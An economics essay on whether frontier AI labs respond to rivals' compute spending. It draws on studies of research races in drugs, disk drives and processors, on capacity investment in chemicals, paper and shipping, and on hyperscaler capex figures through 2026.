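A convincing test would start with an event that changed one lab's compute for reasons unrelated to demand for AI or technical progress, and that could affect other labs only through the first lab's response. A delay at a shared chip supplier would not qualify, nor would a new law that the other labs expected to face next. Some setbacks hit only one lab, but during a chip shortage a rival may buy the chips this frees up without reacting to the lab itself.

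The researcher would also need data on each lab's compute contracts and research share, not just hyperscaler capex. The data would need to cover several years because compute plans change slowly.

Even with all this, there would be very few observations. Leary and Roberts had 80,279, each covering one company in one year, while five labs over four years would provide 20.

Suppose an event raises a rival's spending by 4, and b is 1/2, so the firm spends 2 more. If the firm's spending normally swings by about 6.3, as in the earlier example, a researcher would need nearly 80 separate events for an 80% chance of detecting the response at the 5% significance level. Watching four firms respond instead of one would reduce the number only to about 73, because the same news affects all four firms' spending.

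A comparison firm that heard the same news but did not compete with the affected rival would help much more. The researcher could subtract its spending and would need about 16 events. But it is hard to think of a company that follows AI news as closely as a frontier lab and buys compute on the same basis, yet does not compete with the other labs. With only four events, even a researcher who could remove the effect of all the shared news would estimate b with a margin of error of about ±0.5. An estimate of zero would then be consistent with a lab that matches half of its rival's increase or one that offsets half of it.

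## Evidence from research races in other industries

Five AI labs provide too few observations to measure how one lab responds to another. Drug, disk drive and processor makers have competed in research for decades and left much better records, but those records do not support a single slope b for all research races. Drug companies seem to respond little to rivals' spending on early research, but they do respond when a rival's drug succeeds or fails. In computer hardware, firms that were behind have often innovated more than the leader, and one study estimates that Intel would have innovated slightly faster without its main competitor.

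### Drug companies

Economists have often treated drug discovery as a prime example of a race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether drug companies do race, using internal data on how much 10 large companies invested in each research program over more than 17 years. Investment by program is more informative than a company's total R&D budget, because the total covers many separate races and two companies with similar totals may hardly compete.

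Cockburn and Henderson's findings look more like independent plans than a race. Rivals' spending on research programs was only very weakly correlated, and the correlation did not hold up after accounting for how promising each field was for everyone. Neither changes in spending nor unexpected spending ("news") was correlated across companies. Spending on a program depended much more on which company ran it and how much that company had spent before, perhaps because research teams are costly to expand or shrink.

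Cockburn and Henderson's other main result is that a company's own research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. They interpret this as evidence that companies learn a lot from one another. In a race where the winner takes everything, a rival's success would instead leave less for everyone else to find.

A weak correlation can still hide a response. In the earlier example of two firms that hear the same news, the correlation between their spending would be zero if each firm cut about 63 cents for every extra dollar the other spent, because the offsetting would cancel the effect of the shared news. Controlling for promising fields removes some of the shared news, but probably not all of it. Rivalry could also have raised every company's spending without making any of them react to small changes, as in the two-firm contest at a tie. Cockburn and Henderson accept that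 their results do not rule out strategic behavior. They also warn that competition may work differently in drug development, when companies test their discoveries on patients. (The Sloan Foundation and four drug companies funded the study.)

Development is easier to study because some of the most important events are outside the companies' control. After Phase 3, the large and expensive final round of trials, a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. The FDA's decision changes that company's position, and its rivals cannot fully predict the outcome. Rao (2015) used these decisions in *Strategic R&D Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* to study whether companies respond to each other. The data cover the 15 largest companies by sales in 294 markets, each a disease or condition, from 1995 to 2008.

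A company in Phase 3 was more likely to continue after the FDA had rejected a rival's drug or a rival had quit. It was less likely to continue when several rivals already had drugs on the market, though this effect was statistically clear only with three. The number of rivals still running trials made no clear difference, although crowded markets did seem to discourage companies from continuing in a wider sample that included smaller companies. This is offsetting, but mostly in response to rivals' results.

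Companies that had not yet started Phase 3 were less likely to start a trial after a rival had quit or the FDA had rejected the rival's drug. Rao suggests that they may have learned from a rival's exit that the disease was hard to treat. The same setback could therefore encourage companies already in the race and discourage those thinking of joining it.

The evidence on rejections is limited because the dataset contains only about 13 of them, or 2.3% of the company-years in which a company had an application under review. Companies also apply only when they expect approval, so the FDA's decisions are not a perfect experiment. The results for launches may understate the offsetting, because a scientific discovery that made trials easier for everyone would increase both drug launches and the number of companies continuing their trials, which would look like matching.

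Rao measures investment by the years a company stays in Phase 3, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on each disease. The data therefore show whether a company quits, but not whether it hires more staff or runs a larger trial when a rival gets close. Competition is a fairly uncommon reason for quitting. In a separate set of 66 drugs abandoned in Phase 3, biotech companies cited "pipeline prioritization", which includes market size and competition, for 12%.

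Because companies' decisions affect each other, Rao also estimated a structural model in which a launched rival lowers the profit from a new drug, and companies take this into account when they decide whether to continue. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to believe. In about three-quarters of markets, the estimate implies that a single launched rival would turn a drug's yearly profit into a loss.

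Investment can rise across an industry even if each company would prefer to invest less when its rivals invest more. In the model, if the FDA made its decisions much faster, applying for approval would become 19% more valuable to a company whose rivals were still far from launching a drug, because it could start selling sooner. If one rival had already applied, applying would become 25% less valuable, because the rival's drug would arrive sooner too. The published version, *Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, concludes that faster decisions could nonetheless lead more companies to start Phase 3.

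### Disk drives and high-end computers

Drug companies can protect a discovery with a patent for years, but a lead in computer hardware was usually much shorter because another firm would soon sell something better.

Disk-drive makers competed to fit more data onto a disk, and the firm with the best drive could take customers from the others. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. This does not fit well with the race models of Harris and Vickers and of Grossman and Shapiro, which predict that the leader puts in more effort. It fits better with Reinganum's work, in which a leader gains less from a new product because the product replaces profits the leader already earns. Suppose the best drive on the market will earn its maker 80. A leader that earns 60 from its current drive gains 20 by developing the new one,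 while a follower that earns 10 gains 70.

Lerner's results give some reason to doubt that copying the leader fully explains why followers advance faster. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when many firms were entering the industry. In both cases, a firm has less reason to watch any particular rival but could presumably still copy one. Lerner also controlled for technological opportunity, how easily firms could raise money, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

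Even so, the study measures innovation rather than spending, so a follower could have innovated more without spending more. It also doesn't show that followers were reacting to the leader's spending, since being behind can be a reason to work harder.

Economists cite Khanna (1995), *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, as further evidence that firms that fall behind try to catch up. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) found that races to patent the same idea are common, particularly in information technology. They compared winners with losers in close races and found that winning caused a firm to do more follow-on research, so winners don't always ease off. The winners' research was also closer to the subject of the patent, possibly because the patent made that line of work more profitable for them.

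In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied whether firms move early to discourage rivals, using the disk-drive industry's switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Across several such changes in disk size, only about half of the established firms ever adopted the new size, and those that did were about two years later than new entrants. Established firms had a reason to wait, because their new drives would take sales from their old ones (economists call this cannibalization), but they also had a reason to hurry, because each firm that adopted early left less profit for those that came later.

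Igami estimated how customers chose between the two sizes, what each cost to make and how much profit firms earned with different numbers of competitors. Igami then modeled firms' decisions to enter, adopt the new size or quit, and estimated the adoption costs that best explained what they did. Finally, Igami removed one motive at a time from the model. In Igami (2013), a draft of the same paper, the share of firms that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points lower among established firms than among entrants. In the model, this gap falls to 5.3 points without cannibalization and rises to 16.5 points if firms ignore their influence on rivals. In the published version, cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap.

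Preemption therefore seems to have made established firms adopt earlier than they otherwise would have. In the draft's model, these firms hurried to adopt while they could still influence their rivals. The yearly adoption rate among those that had not yet adopted rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand for the new drives took off. It then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the drives and another would have earned too little.

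These results are simulations from a model fitted to one industry, so they do not measure how firms responded to a particular rival. In the model, disk-drive makers compete by choosing how many drives to sell, an assumption that tends to produce offsetting. The draft gives no margins of error for the adoption costs, because small changes in those costs can abruptly shift the model's firms from one pattern of behavior to another.

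### Intel with and without AMD

For two decades, Intel and AMD have been the standard example of a rivalry that keeps both firms innovating. Goettler and Gordon (2011) tested this claim in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, using quarterly data from 1993 to 2004. During that period, the two firms sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers, and processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. AMD was usually behind Intel and spent about a quarter as much on R&D.

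Intel competes with AMD throughout the data, so Goettler and Gordon had to build a structural model to study Intel without AMD. Each quarter in the model, firms set prices and research spending, and research gives them a chance of improving their processor by one step. Customers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep their old one. Goettler and Gordon chose the parameter values that best reproduced actual prices, sales and rates of innovation, then simulated two other markets, one without AMD and one in which Intel faced an exact copy of itself.

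| Simulated market | Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | Industry research spending per quarter | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $830 million | $194 |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $1,672 million | $297 |
| Intel and an equal copy | 50.1% | $652 million | $147 |
| Intel and an equal copy, no learning from each other | 43.8% | $486 million | $158 |

In the model, rivalry between Intel and AMD reduces research spending. Without AMD, Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two firms spent together, but innovated only about 4% faster because research has diminishing returns. Customers would still have been worse off without AMD, by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been around 50% higher.

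The explanation depends on how long processors last. In 2004, 82% of people buying a computer were replacing an old one. A monopolist can keep selling to such customers only by making something much better than what it sold them before, and it can charge a lot for the improvement. A firm with a close competitor also needs to improve but earns less from it. If enough first-time customers had entered the market, this pressure to improve would have been weaker, and Intel would have innovated less as a monopolist than in competition with AMD. The result also reverses if firms set prices without considering how today's sales reduce tomorrow's, so the 4% figure can't safely be applied to other industries. A statistical test also rejects the model, which is common for models of this kind.

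The model is more useful for showing how a firm's effort depends on its lead. When Goettler and Gordon modeled two equal firms that cannot learn from each other, both competed hard at first to become the leader. The firm that falls behind struggles to catch up and stops innovating once it is seven steps behind, after which the leader also slows down. If the follower starts to gain ground, the leader speeds up, and it works hardest when the follower is one step behind. This pattern resembles the race models in which a firm that is far enough behind gives up.

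If the two firms can learn from each other, catching up is easier than moving ahead, so they tend to stay close and take turns leading. The leader then makes less effort as its rival catches up, because losing the lead is not permanent. Leading instead of following is worth about $75 billion, compared with more than $300 billion when the firms cannot learn from each other. So a follower's progress can make the leader spend either more or less on research, depending on how much each firm learns from the other.

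The real firms' accounts are less informative. Both firms spent a fairly constant share of revenue on R&D, as they would if each set its research budget from its own sales. But those sales depended partly on the quality of the other firm's processors.

A rival's strength seems to matter as well as its presence. In another simulation, Goettler and Gordon reserved part of the market for Intel, and innovation was fastest when AMD could not sell to half of the customers. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied how the number of rivals affected innovation in disk drives as about a dozen makers merged into three. They found a plateau-shaped relationship, so beyond some point another competitor makes little difference. Their simulations suggest that regulators should stop mergers once five or fewer firms remain. If something similar held for AI, losing one of five labs would matter more than losing one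 of twelve, but the study doesn't show how much each remaining lab would respond.

### Races in the laboratory

In real industries, firms are ahead or behind for reasons that also affect their spending. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the prizes and rules themselves and paying volunteers to act as firms.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which players paid for a chance to move their technology up one step. The experiments increased competition by reducing what firms earned when they were tied. This should make moving ahead more valuable and catching up less valuable. Suppose a leader earns 10, a follower earns nothing and tied firms earn 4 each. Moving ahead from a tie is worth 6, and catching up is worth 4. If competition lowers the earnings at a tie to 1, moving ahead is worth 9 and catching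 up only 1.

The players behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Stronger competition made firms that were level with their rivals invest more and made followers invest less, especially when the game was short. It also reduced the share of time that firms spent level. Players responded both to the gap and to what closing it was worth, as theory predicts. But the experimenters varied the payoffs, not a rival's spending, so the result doesn't give a value for b.

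Older experiments fit the theory less well. Zizzo (2002) tested a version of Harris and Vickers's race in stages and found only limited support for the model. Leaders did not generally invest more than followers. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races that offer one prize after another, with no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether the firms continue to compete or one of them becomes the permanent leader. The players' behavior changed much less than the theory predicts, but they did invest most when they were close together, and in most versions of the game one player eventually pulled well ahead.

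Together, the experiments suggest that people try harder in a close race, but that their judgments of how much harder the leader or the follower should try are less accurate than those from the models.

In contest experiments, people have also repeatedly spent more than theory predicts. Explanations include simple mistakes and the pleasure of winning. If both labs in the earlier $100 million contest spent $36 million instead of $25 million, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, but its expected gain would fall from $25 million to $14 million.

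This kind of overspending is easy to mistake for matching. If one lab spends $36 million, the other's best response is to spend $24 million, slightly less than before. A lab that also spends $36 million may be responding to its rival, or it may want to win and would have spent that much anyway. Volunteers playing for small sums are also a poor guide to companies whose spending needs the approval of a board and, often, of outside investors. Still, the experiments make it less safe to assume that labs would spend only what they could justify by expected profits.

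### Which race is most like frontier AI

The forum post *Is AI like disk drives* raises the question of whether the payoffs in AI might lead firms behind the leader to innovate more, as in Lerner's study. The answer depends first on the prize. A drug company that wins a patent can often keep competitors away for 10 years or more. An AI lab with the best model usually has an advantage only until a rival releases a better one, so its position is closer to that of a disk-drive or processor maker. The comparison would fail if labs expected one breakthrough to give its owner a lasting lead. They would then be in a single race for an enormous prize, and in some versions of Doraszelski's model, a very large prize makes firms switch from offsetting to matching. None of the industries above offered a prize of that size.

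After a release, progress in AI is about as visible as progress in processors, since anyone can test the model, just as anyone could buy an Intel chip and measure its speed. A lab knows much less about its rivals' unreleased models or research shares. Phase 3 drug trials are more open, because US rules require companies to list them in a public database. Even so, Rao found clearer responses to rivals' trial results than to the number of trials under way. AI labs may also respond more to what their rivals release than to what those rivals spend.

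Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, which is largely why AMD could keep up. AI labs have no such general arrangement, but researchers move between them, some methods become public, and developers can train their own models on the answers of a rival's model. According to Cockburn and Henderson, drug discovery also had large spillovers, and drug companies showed little sign of reacting to each other's spending.

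AI differs most from the other industries in how quickly a follower can catch up. Companies spent an average of 4.6 years in Phase 3, and AMD, which was behind Intel at the start of 1993, drew level only in mid-2000. A leading AI lab may lose its lead within months. This makes a follower less likely to give up, as followers do in the model without learning, and the lead more likely to change hands.

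Processors are probably the closest match to AI overall, because progress is visible and firms learn a lot from each other, although disk drives are closer in the number of competitors and in how often new firms took over. If the processor model applied to AI, a lab slightly behind would keep working hard, and the leader might ease off a little as others caught up. Even without AMD, Intel would have had to innovate to persuade customers to replace their old processors, but AI labs have less of this pressure because their customers usually pay by the month or by usage, and many are first-time customers. Rivalry is therefore more likely to raise research spending in AI than it was in processors.

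The drug trials may be more informative for a lab considering a pause, though, because they show what companies did after a real competitor dropped out. Companies already in Phase 3 became more likely to continue. But a drug company that quits a market seldom comes back, whereas a lab that pauses keeps its staff and earlier models and could return within months. Its rivals would therefore have less reason to treat the market as theirs.

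## Evidence from capacity investment in other industries

In some ways, buying compute is more like building a paper mill than running a research program, because capacity comes in large units that take years to deliver, and a buyer that changes its mind usually loses money. Economists' studies of chemicals, paper and shipping only partly fit the idea that rivals race to build capacity. One firm's new plant tends to deter rivals' investment only temporarily, and established firms rarely build spare capacity to keep others out. Shipowners seem to overbuild partly because they give too little thought to each other's orders.

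### Large units, long waits and sunk costs

Investment is *lumpy* when capacity comes only in big steps. In newsprint, for example, the average project added 2.6% to the whole industry's capacity (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010, *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*).

Suppose demand has grown enough to fill one new plant, and two companies are thinking of building it. A plant earns 50 if only one company builds and loses 20 if both do. Each company therefore wants to build only if the other doesn't, which gives it a strong reason to move first. If neither can see what the other is doing and both reason the same way, each builds with probability 5/7, the point at which building earns nothing on average. Both then build 51% of the time, and 8% of the time neither does.

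A construction lag makes this problem worse, because a rival's order may not become visible capacity for years. A company that waits for demand to arrive will also be short of capacity for as long as its plant takes to build. *The Capacity Expansion Process in a Growing Oligopoly*, a study of corn milling, points out that such a company loses sales at once and may weaken its long-run position, while a company that builds too much may have to carry the fixed costs for a long time. Lags also lengthen when many firms are investing, which is another reason to order before a queue forms. Kalouptsidi (2014) examines this problem for cargo ships in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*.

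A cost is *sunk* if the company cannot recover it by selling the plant or using it for something else. Sunk costs are a reason to wait when demand is uncertain, as in Weeds's model, but they also make an early plant a more credible deterrent, as in Dixit's. In a model by Besanko and colleagues, firms consider how a race would end before they start one. Each of two firms can add a unit of capacity, remove one or do nothing in every period, and neither knows exactly what building would cost the other. If their products are similar and they can recover some of the cost of a plant, both may keep building while their capacities are roughly equal. Once one firm is clearly ahead, the building stops, and the losing firm leads in removing capacity. If firms could never remove capacity, they would have no reason to race, because they would expect a permanent glut.

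This may explain why UK brick makers seem to have avoided building at the same time while newsprint makers raced. Closing a brick kiln temporarily is risky because a kiln that has cooled can collapse when relit, whereas newsprint makers can convert their machines to make better paper. But in some cases the model allows firms with the same costs and demand either to race or not, depending on what they expect of each other.

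### Whether building first keeps rivals out

The main study of how firms react to a rival's new plant is Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, which covers 24 chemical products. When one firm invested, its rivals became less likely to expand, but the effect was temporary. Large firms tended to keep their market shares, while smaller firms tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. Gilbert and Lieberman conclude that investing first reduces the risk that rivals will build redundant plants at the same time, which helps the industry avoid overcapacity, but does not bring a lasting gain in market share.

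In this study, the sign of b seems to depend on the length of the period measured. If two chemical firms took turns adding a plant, one in even years and the other in odd years, they would appear to offset each other perfectly from year to year. Over a decade, each would add five plants, and someone who saw only the ten-year totals might conclude that they match. Quarterly figures for AI companies could mislead in the same way, especially if a company tends to pause after a large purchase.

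A large firm that adds capacity to keep its market share is matching its rivals. To hold a 30% share, it must add 30 tons for every 70 its rivals add, so b is about 0.43. For a firm with a 5% share, b would be only about 0.05. However, shares also stay constant if every firm grows with the market and ignores the others. The small firms' timing is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a common shock.

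Established firms seem to rarely overbuild to keep out new competitors. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) used statistical models of investment and individual case histories to study 38 chemical products, and found that established firms rarely did so. They generally invested similarly to entrants. If deterrence had been a major motive, they should have invested differently, since they had a position to defend. The result supports Dixit's view that firms would not leave capacity idle as a threat.

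*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) examined 39 products and found that established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a new firm entered, but cut their investment to make room when another established firm expanded. In less concentrated industries, established firms did not treat entrants and other established firms differently. Frontier AI is concentrated, so a lab might similarly invest faster when a newcomer enters and cut back when an established rival expands. A single b estimated across all its competitors could then be near zero, even though the lab was responding to every one of them.

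The best-known case of preemption is DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. In the early 1970s, when it already had more than a third of the market, DuPont began building a plant twice the normal size to discourage rivals from expanding. Besanko and colleagues trace DuPont's later dominance of the North American industry to this strategy, citing Ghemawat (1984), *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*.

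The market was well suited to preemption. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of teaching slides, describes the pigment as a commodity and puts the price elasticity of demand at −0.3 in the 1970s, so the industry would have had to cut prices by roughly 10% to sell 3% more. Any rival that built a plant in addition to DuPont's would have faced a sharp fall in prices. Most of DuPont's rivals were also much smaller, with market shares between 4% and 14%, although one had 23%.

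But DuPont might have expanded anyway. Only DuPont had a continuous process for making the pigment from low-grade ore, and that process accounted for two-thirds of its capacity. A company that can produce more cheaply than its competitors has a good reason to grow whether or not it wants to discourage them. Economists also remember this case because it was unusual, so it shows that preemption can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

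Firms may build unusually large plants for reasons other than rivalry. In *Market Growth, Economies of Scale, and Plant Size*, Lieberman (1987) found that new chemical plants for 22 products became larger over time, but this trend was unrelated to how concentrated the market was or how fast it was growing. Firms built closer to the largest size that current technology allowed. If data centers follow the same pattern, a series of record-breaking sites could reflect better engineering as much as competition.

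### Announcements that rivals can hear

In the example of the two companies and one plant, both would gain from avoiding a duplicate. The simplest way is for one to announce that it is building, and the other stays out if it believes the announcement. But this gives each company a reason to announce even if it hasn't decided to build, so the other may not believe it.

*Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) examines which announced expansions North American companies later abandoned, across eleven kinds of pulp and paper, and how rival projects they could not have anticipated affected those decisions. In the supplementary results, each unexpected project that rivals announced in the following year raised the odds of abandonment (the chance of abandoning a project divided by the chance of completing it) by about 25%, or about 63% if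 the rival project was in the same region. For a project with a 20% risk of abandonment, one unexpected rival project would raise the risk to about 24%, or to 29% if it was nearby.

On average, then, paper companies offset each other's plans. But while unexpected announcements led companies to abandon projects in the less concentrated industries, they made companies more likely to go ahead in the more concentrated ones. Besanko and colleagues mention only the result for more concentrated industries when they describe the study as evidence of a race to add capacity.

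The result for concentrated industries is probably more relevant to AI, but it is also the one that shared news of strong demand could most easily explain. Christensen and Caves control for unexpected changes in market growth and in how fully mills were running, but these controls probably account for only part of the effect of shared news.

The wording of an announcement predicted abandonment much better than anything rivals did. Christensen and Caves found that the odds of abandonment were about 30 times higher for projects announced without a date, which would turn a 20% risk into one of almost 90%. Companies with small market shares announced a disproportionate number of projects and also abandoned more of them, partly because more of their projects were on new sites. A company's record of completing earlier projects made no statistically clear difference on any of the six measures of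 reputation they tried, so it is doubtful that companies finished projects just to keep their announcements credible.

Christensen and Caves compare the process to a continual auction, in which companies bid for the available demand by announcing projects and some later withdraw. If AI companies' announcements work like this, a competitor's plans should change soon after an announcement, before construction starts. They should also change more after a firm announcement, with a date and a site, than after a vague one. However, AI companies also announce data centers to impress investors and to secure suppliers and power, so an abandoned project was not necessarily a bluff aimed at rivals.

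Announcing a large investment may also commit a company to very little. In a model by Ruble (2016), the first company to invest does best by splitting a large project in two. It builds one part early to establish its position and the rest only if conditions turn out well. A company that did this with a data center could announce the full size at the start, and a rival that matched it would be matching capacity that might never be built.

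Cancellations are just as hard to interpret. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers delay abandoning a failing project because abandoning it makes them look bad, and wait for an industry-wide shock so that they can "blend in with the crowd". Several AI companies might therefore cancel data centers in the same month without responding to one another, because each had known for a year that its project was in trouble and was waiting for such a shock.

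### Overbuilding because firms forget their rivals

All the explanations so far assume that firms think carefully about what their rivals will do. The best evidence that they sometimes don't comes from shipping. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied the returns to owning dry bulk ships, which carry loose cargo such as grain and ore. When ships were earning a lot, used ships became expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but the returns that followed were low. High earnings did not last, mainly because the new ships competed for the same cargo. Yet ship prices swung far more than they would have if buyers had expected earnings to fall.

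Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes. Shipowners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it will, and they do not fully allow for the ships that other owners will order in response. Greenwood and Hanson estimated a model that included both mistakes and found that both were necessary to account for the evidence.

The earlier example of two companies that rent out computing power shows how expensive the second mistake can be. The price is 150 minus the total number of units, and each unit costs 30 to build. Suppose each company expects its rival to build only half as many units as it actually will, or forgets about its rival.

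| How much of the rival's building each company foresees | Units each builds | Profit each expects | Profit each gets | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | −1/2 |
| Half of it | 48 | 2,304 | 1,152 | −1/4 |
| None of it | 60 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |

If two companies ignore each other, each builds as much as it would if it were alone, and together they build so much that neither makes any money. An observer might call this a reckless race, although neither company was paying attention to the other. Telling companies less about their rivals' plans might reduce overbuilding if they overbuild because they watch each other too closely, but telling them more would help if they overbuild because they ignore each other.

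There are reasons for caution about the shipping result. Greenwood and Hanson infer the neglect from prices, orders and returns rather than from shipowners' stated expectations. Low returns after a boom could also mean that investors were willing to accept less at such times, not that they made a mistake. The finding also may not extend to other kinds of ship. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, tested the same two ideas on container ships and found that investors expected high earnings to last longer than they did, but found no clear evidence that they neglected competition.

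AI companies that made the shipowners' mistake would order chips based on current rental prices and unmet demand, without accounting for competitors' data centers due to open at the same time as their own. If a rival cancelled a project, they would not change their plans until rental prices changed, whereas a company that watched its rivals closely would adjust as soon as it heard the news. A glut alone would not prove that companies had ignored their rivals, because they could have forecast their rivals' building perfectly and still been wrong about demand.

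### How data centers differ

AI chips lose value much faster than ships or paper machines because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Railroads, steelmakers and tanker owners suffered from excess capacity for decades, but surplus AI chips would become obsolete much sooner. A lead in chips would also fade sooner. A company that bought a huge number of them to discourage a rival would have to do so again a few years later, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to give up. In the examples that Besanko and colleagues calculate, faster depreciation makes preemption races more likely.

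The owner of a data center can also rent it out, so building too much costs less than it would for a brick maker. In the same model, this too makes races more likely, because a firm that loses can recover part of what it spent. But it also makes winning less useful, since a firm may rent its spare chips to the competitor it was trying to discourage. SpaceX, for instance, now rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

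How much of the cost is sunk depends on who is paying. A cloud company that owns chips can look for another customer, while a lab that has signed a long contract may owe the money whether or not it needs the chips. Shipping is probably the closest comparison for the cloud companies, because shipowners can also sell or hire out ships they don't need. A lab with a long contract it cannot pass on is more like the brick makers, who had good reason to avoid building at the same time as each other.

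Buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips inside them. If AI companies are trying to preempt one another, they may therefore do it more by securing sites with enough electricity, which a rival cannot easily replace, than by ordering chips.

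## What AI companies' spending and compute records show

Capital spending by the largest data center builders was flat in 2023 and has since risen every year at almost all of them. A jump in demand and a shortage that affected them all explain this pattern at least as well as efforts to match rivals do. The companies that departed from the pattern are more informative because their reasons are easier to see.

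### The figures and what they leave out

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects five companies' annual capex from their official filings. The table adds the 2026 plans and third-quarter spending that Fitzgerald compiled in October, Quiroz-Gutierrez's report of the plan for SpaceX, and Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

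| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | about 45 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| SpaceX, including xAI | – | – | – | – | up to 88 | – |
| OpenAI (compute bill) | – | – | – | 16 | 50 | – |
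| Anthropic (compute bill) | – | – | – | about 7 | – | about 6 |

The latest quarter is the third of 2026, or the second for Anthropic. Microsoft's quarterly figure is Fitzgerald's four-company total minus the figures for the other three. Anthropic's 2025 figure is derived from reports that its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. For xAI's earlier years, Wachter and Wachter give only a combined estimate for xAI and four specialist cloud companies, which is about $17 billion for 2024 and $38 billion for 2025.

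The rows do not all measure the same thing. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent last quarter. Oracle's figure leaves out chips that its customers supply or pay for in advance. Meta will pay only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and then lease the buildings, so most of that cost will never appear in its capex.

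Microsoft's row is the most misleading because its annual figures cover years ending in June. Microsoft spent $64.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and, according to Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, $83.1 billion in calendar 2025. Leases probably add to the confusion, because only some companies count them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds new finance leases to cash spending and arrives at nearly $500 billion for the same five companies in 2025, compared with Wachter and Wachter's total of $381 billion.

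The two compute bills also overlap with the capex in the rows above them. OpenAI's $16 billion was largely rent for chips that other companies had bought, so adding it to those companies' capex would count some chips twice.

Physical capacity is a better basis for comparing the labs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converts the last figure to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and estimates at least 1 million for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts, or about 70% of OpenAI's. That ratio is much higher than the ratio of the two companies' bills, perhaps because Anthropic expanded late in the year.

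### How closely spending moves together

The correlation between the capex of any two of the five large companies from 2022 to 2026 is above 0.96, using the midpoints of their plans for 2026. This is almost no evidence that they match one another's spending, because any two series that grow quickly will correlate. For example, Alphabet's capex has a correlation of 0.89 with the calendar year.

In 2024, right after a flat year, capex rose by 57% at Amazon, 58% at Microsoft, 63% at Alphabet and 40% at Meta. These companies earn their money in quite different ways, so such similar increases probably did not come from four unconnected plans. They could have come from a shared response to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, whether or not the companies were also matching each other. Because of the reflection problem, annual totals cannot separate matching from a shared response.

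The companies' capex growth has since diverged. In the third quarter of 2026, capex was 118% higher than a year earlier at Amazon, 114% higher at Alphabet and 80% higher at Meta. Based on Fitzgerald's totals, it was only about 30% higher at Microsoft. This does not fit well with the idea that all four closely match one another's capex, but Microsoft may be expanding in other ways. Its commitments to leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

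A company planning independently might set its budget from its current income, in which case it would slow its spending as cash ran out. Epoch AI found that the five companies' combined capex was growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by only 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash from operations at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta later that year. Both companies already had negative free cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon. This is evidence against plans based on current income, but a company that expected large future sales could still have decided to spend this much independently of its rivals.

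The companies would be easier to tell apart if their spending stopped growing. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* includes analysts' forecasts that combined capex will level off at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

### Who moves first

Microsoft looks like an early leader. It raised capital expenditure by 18% in its fiscal year to June 2023, while Alphabet's barely changed in calendar 2023 and Amazon and Meta cut theirs. The others increased their spending in 2024, which is consistent with following Microsoft. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so it may simply have learned of coming advances in AI before the others did.

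The 2026 announcements are also hard to interpret. On February 4, Alphabet announced a plan to spend $175–185 billion, and the next day Amazon announced one of about $200 billion. Amazon could hardly have put together that budget overnight, so the order reflects the companies' earnings dates. In April, Alphabet raised its range by $5 billion and Meta raised its own by $10 billion. Amazon kept its plan until July, when it added $20 billion, according to Fitzgerald's tally for that month.

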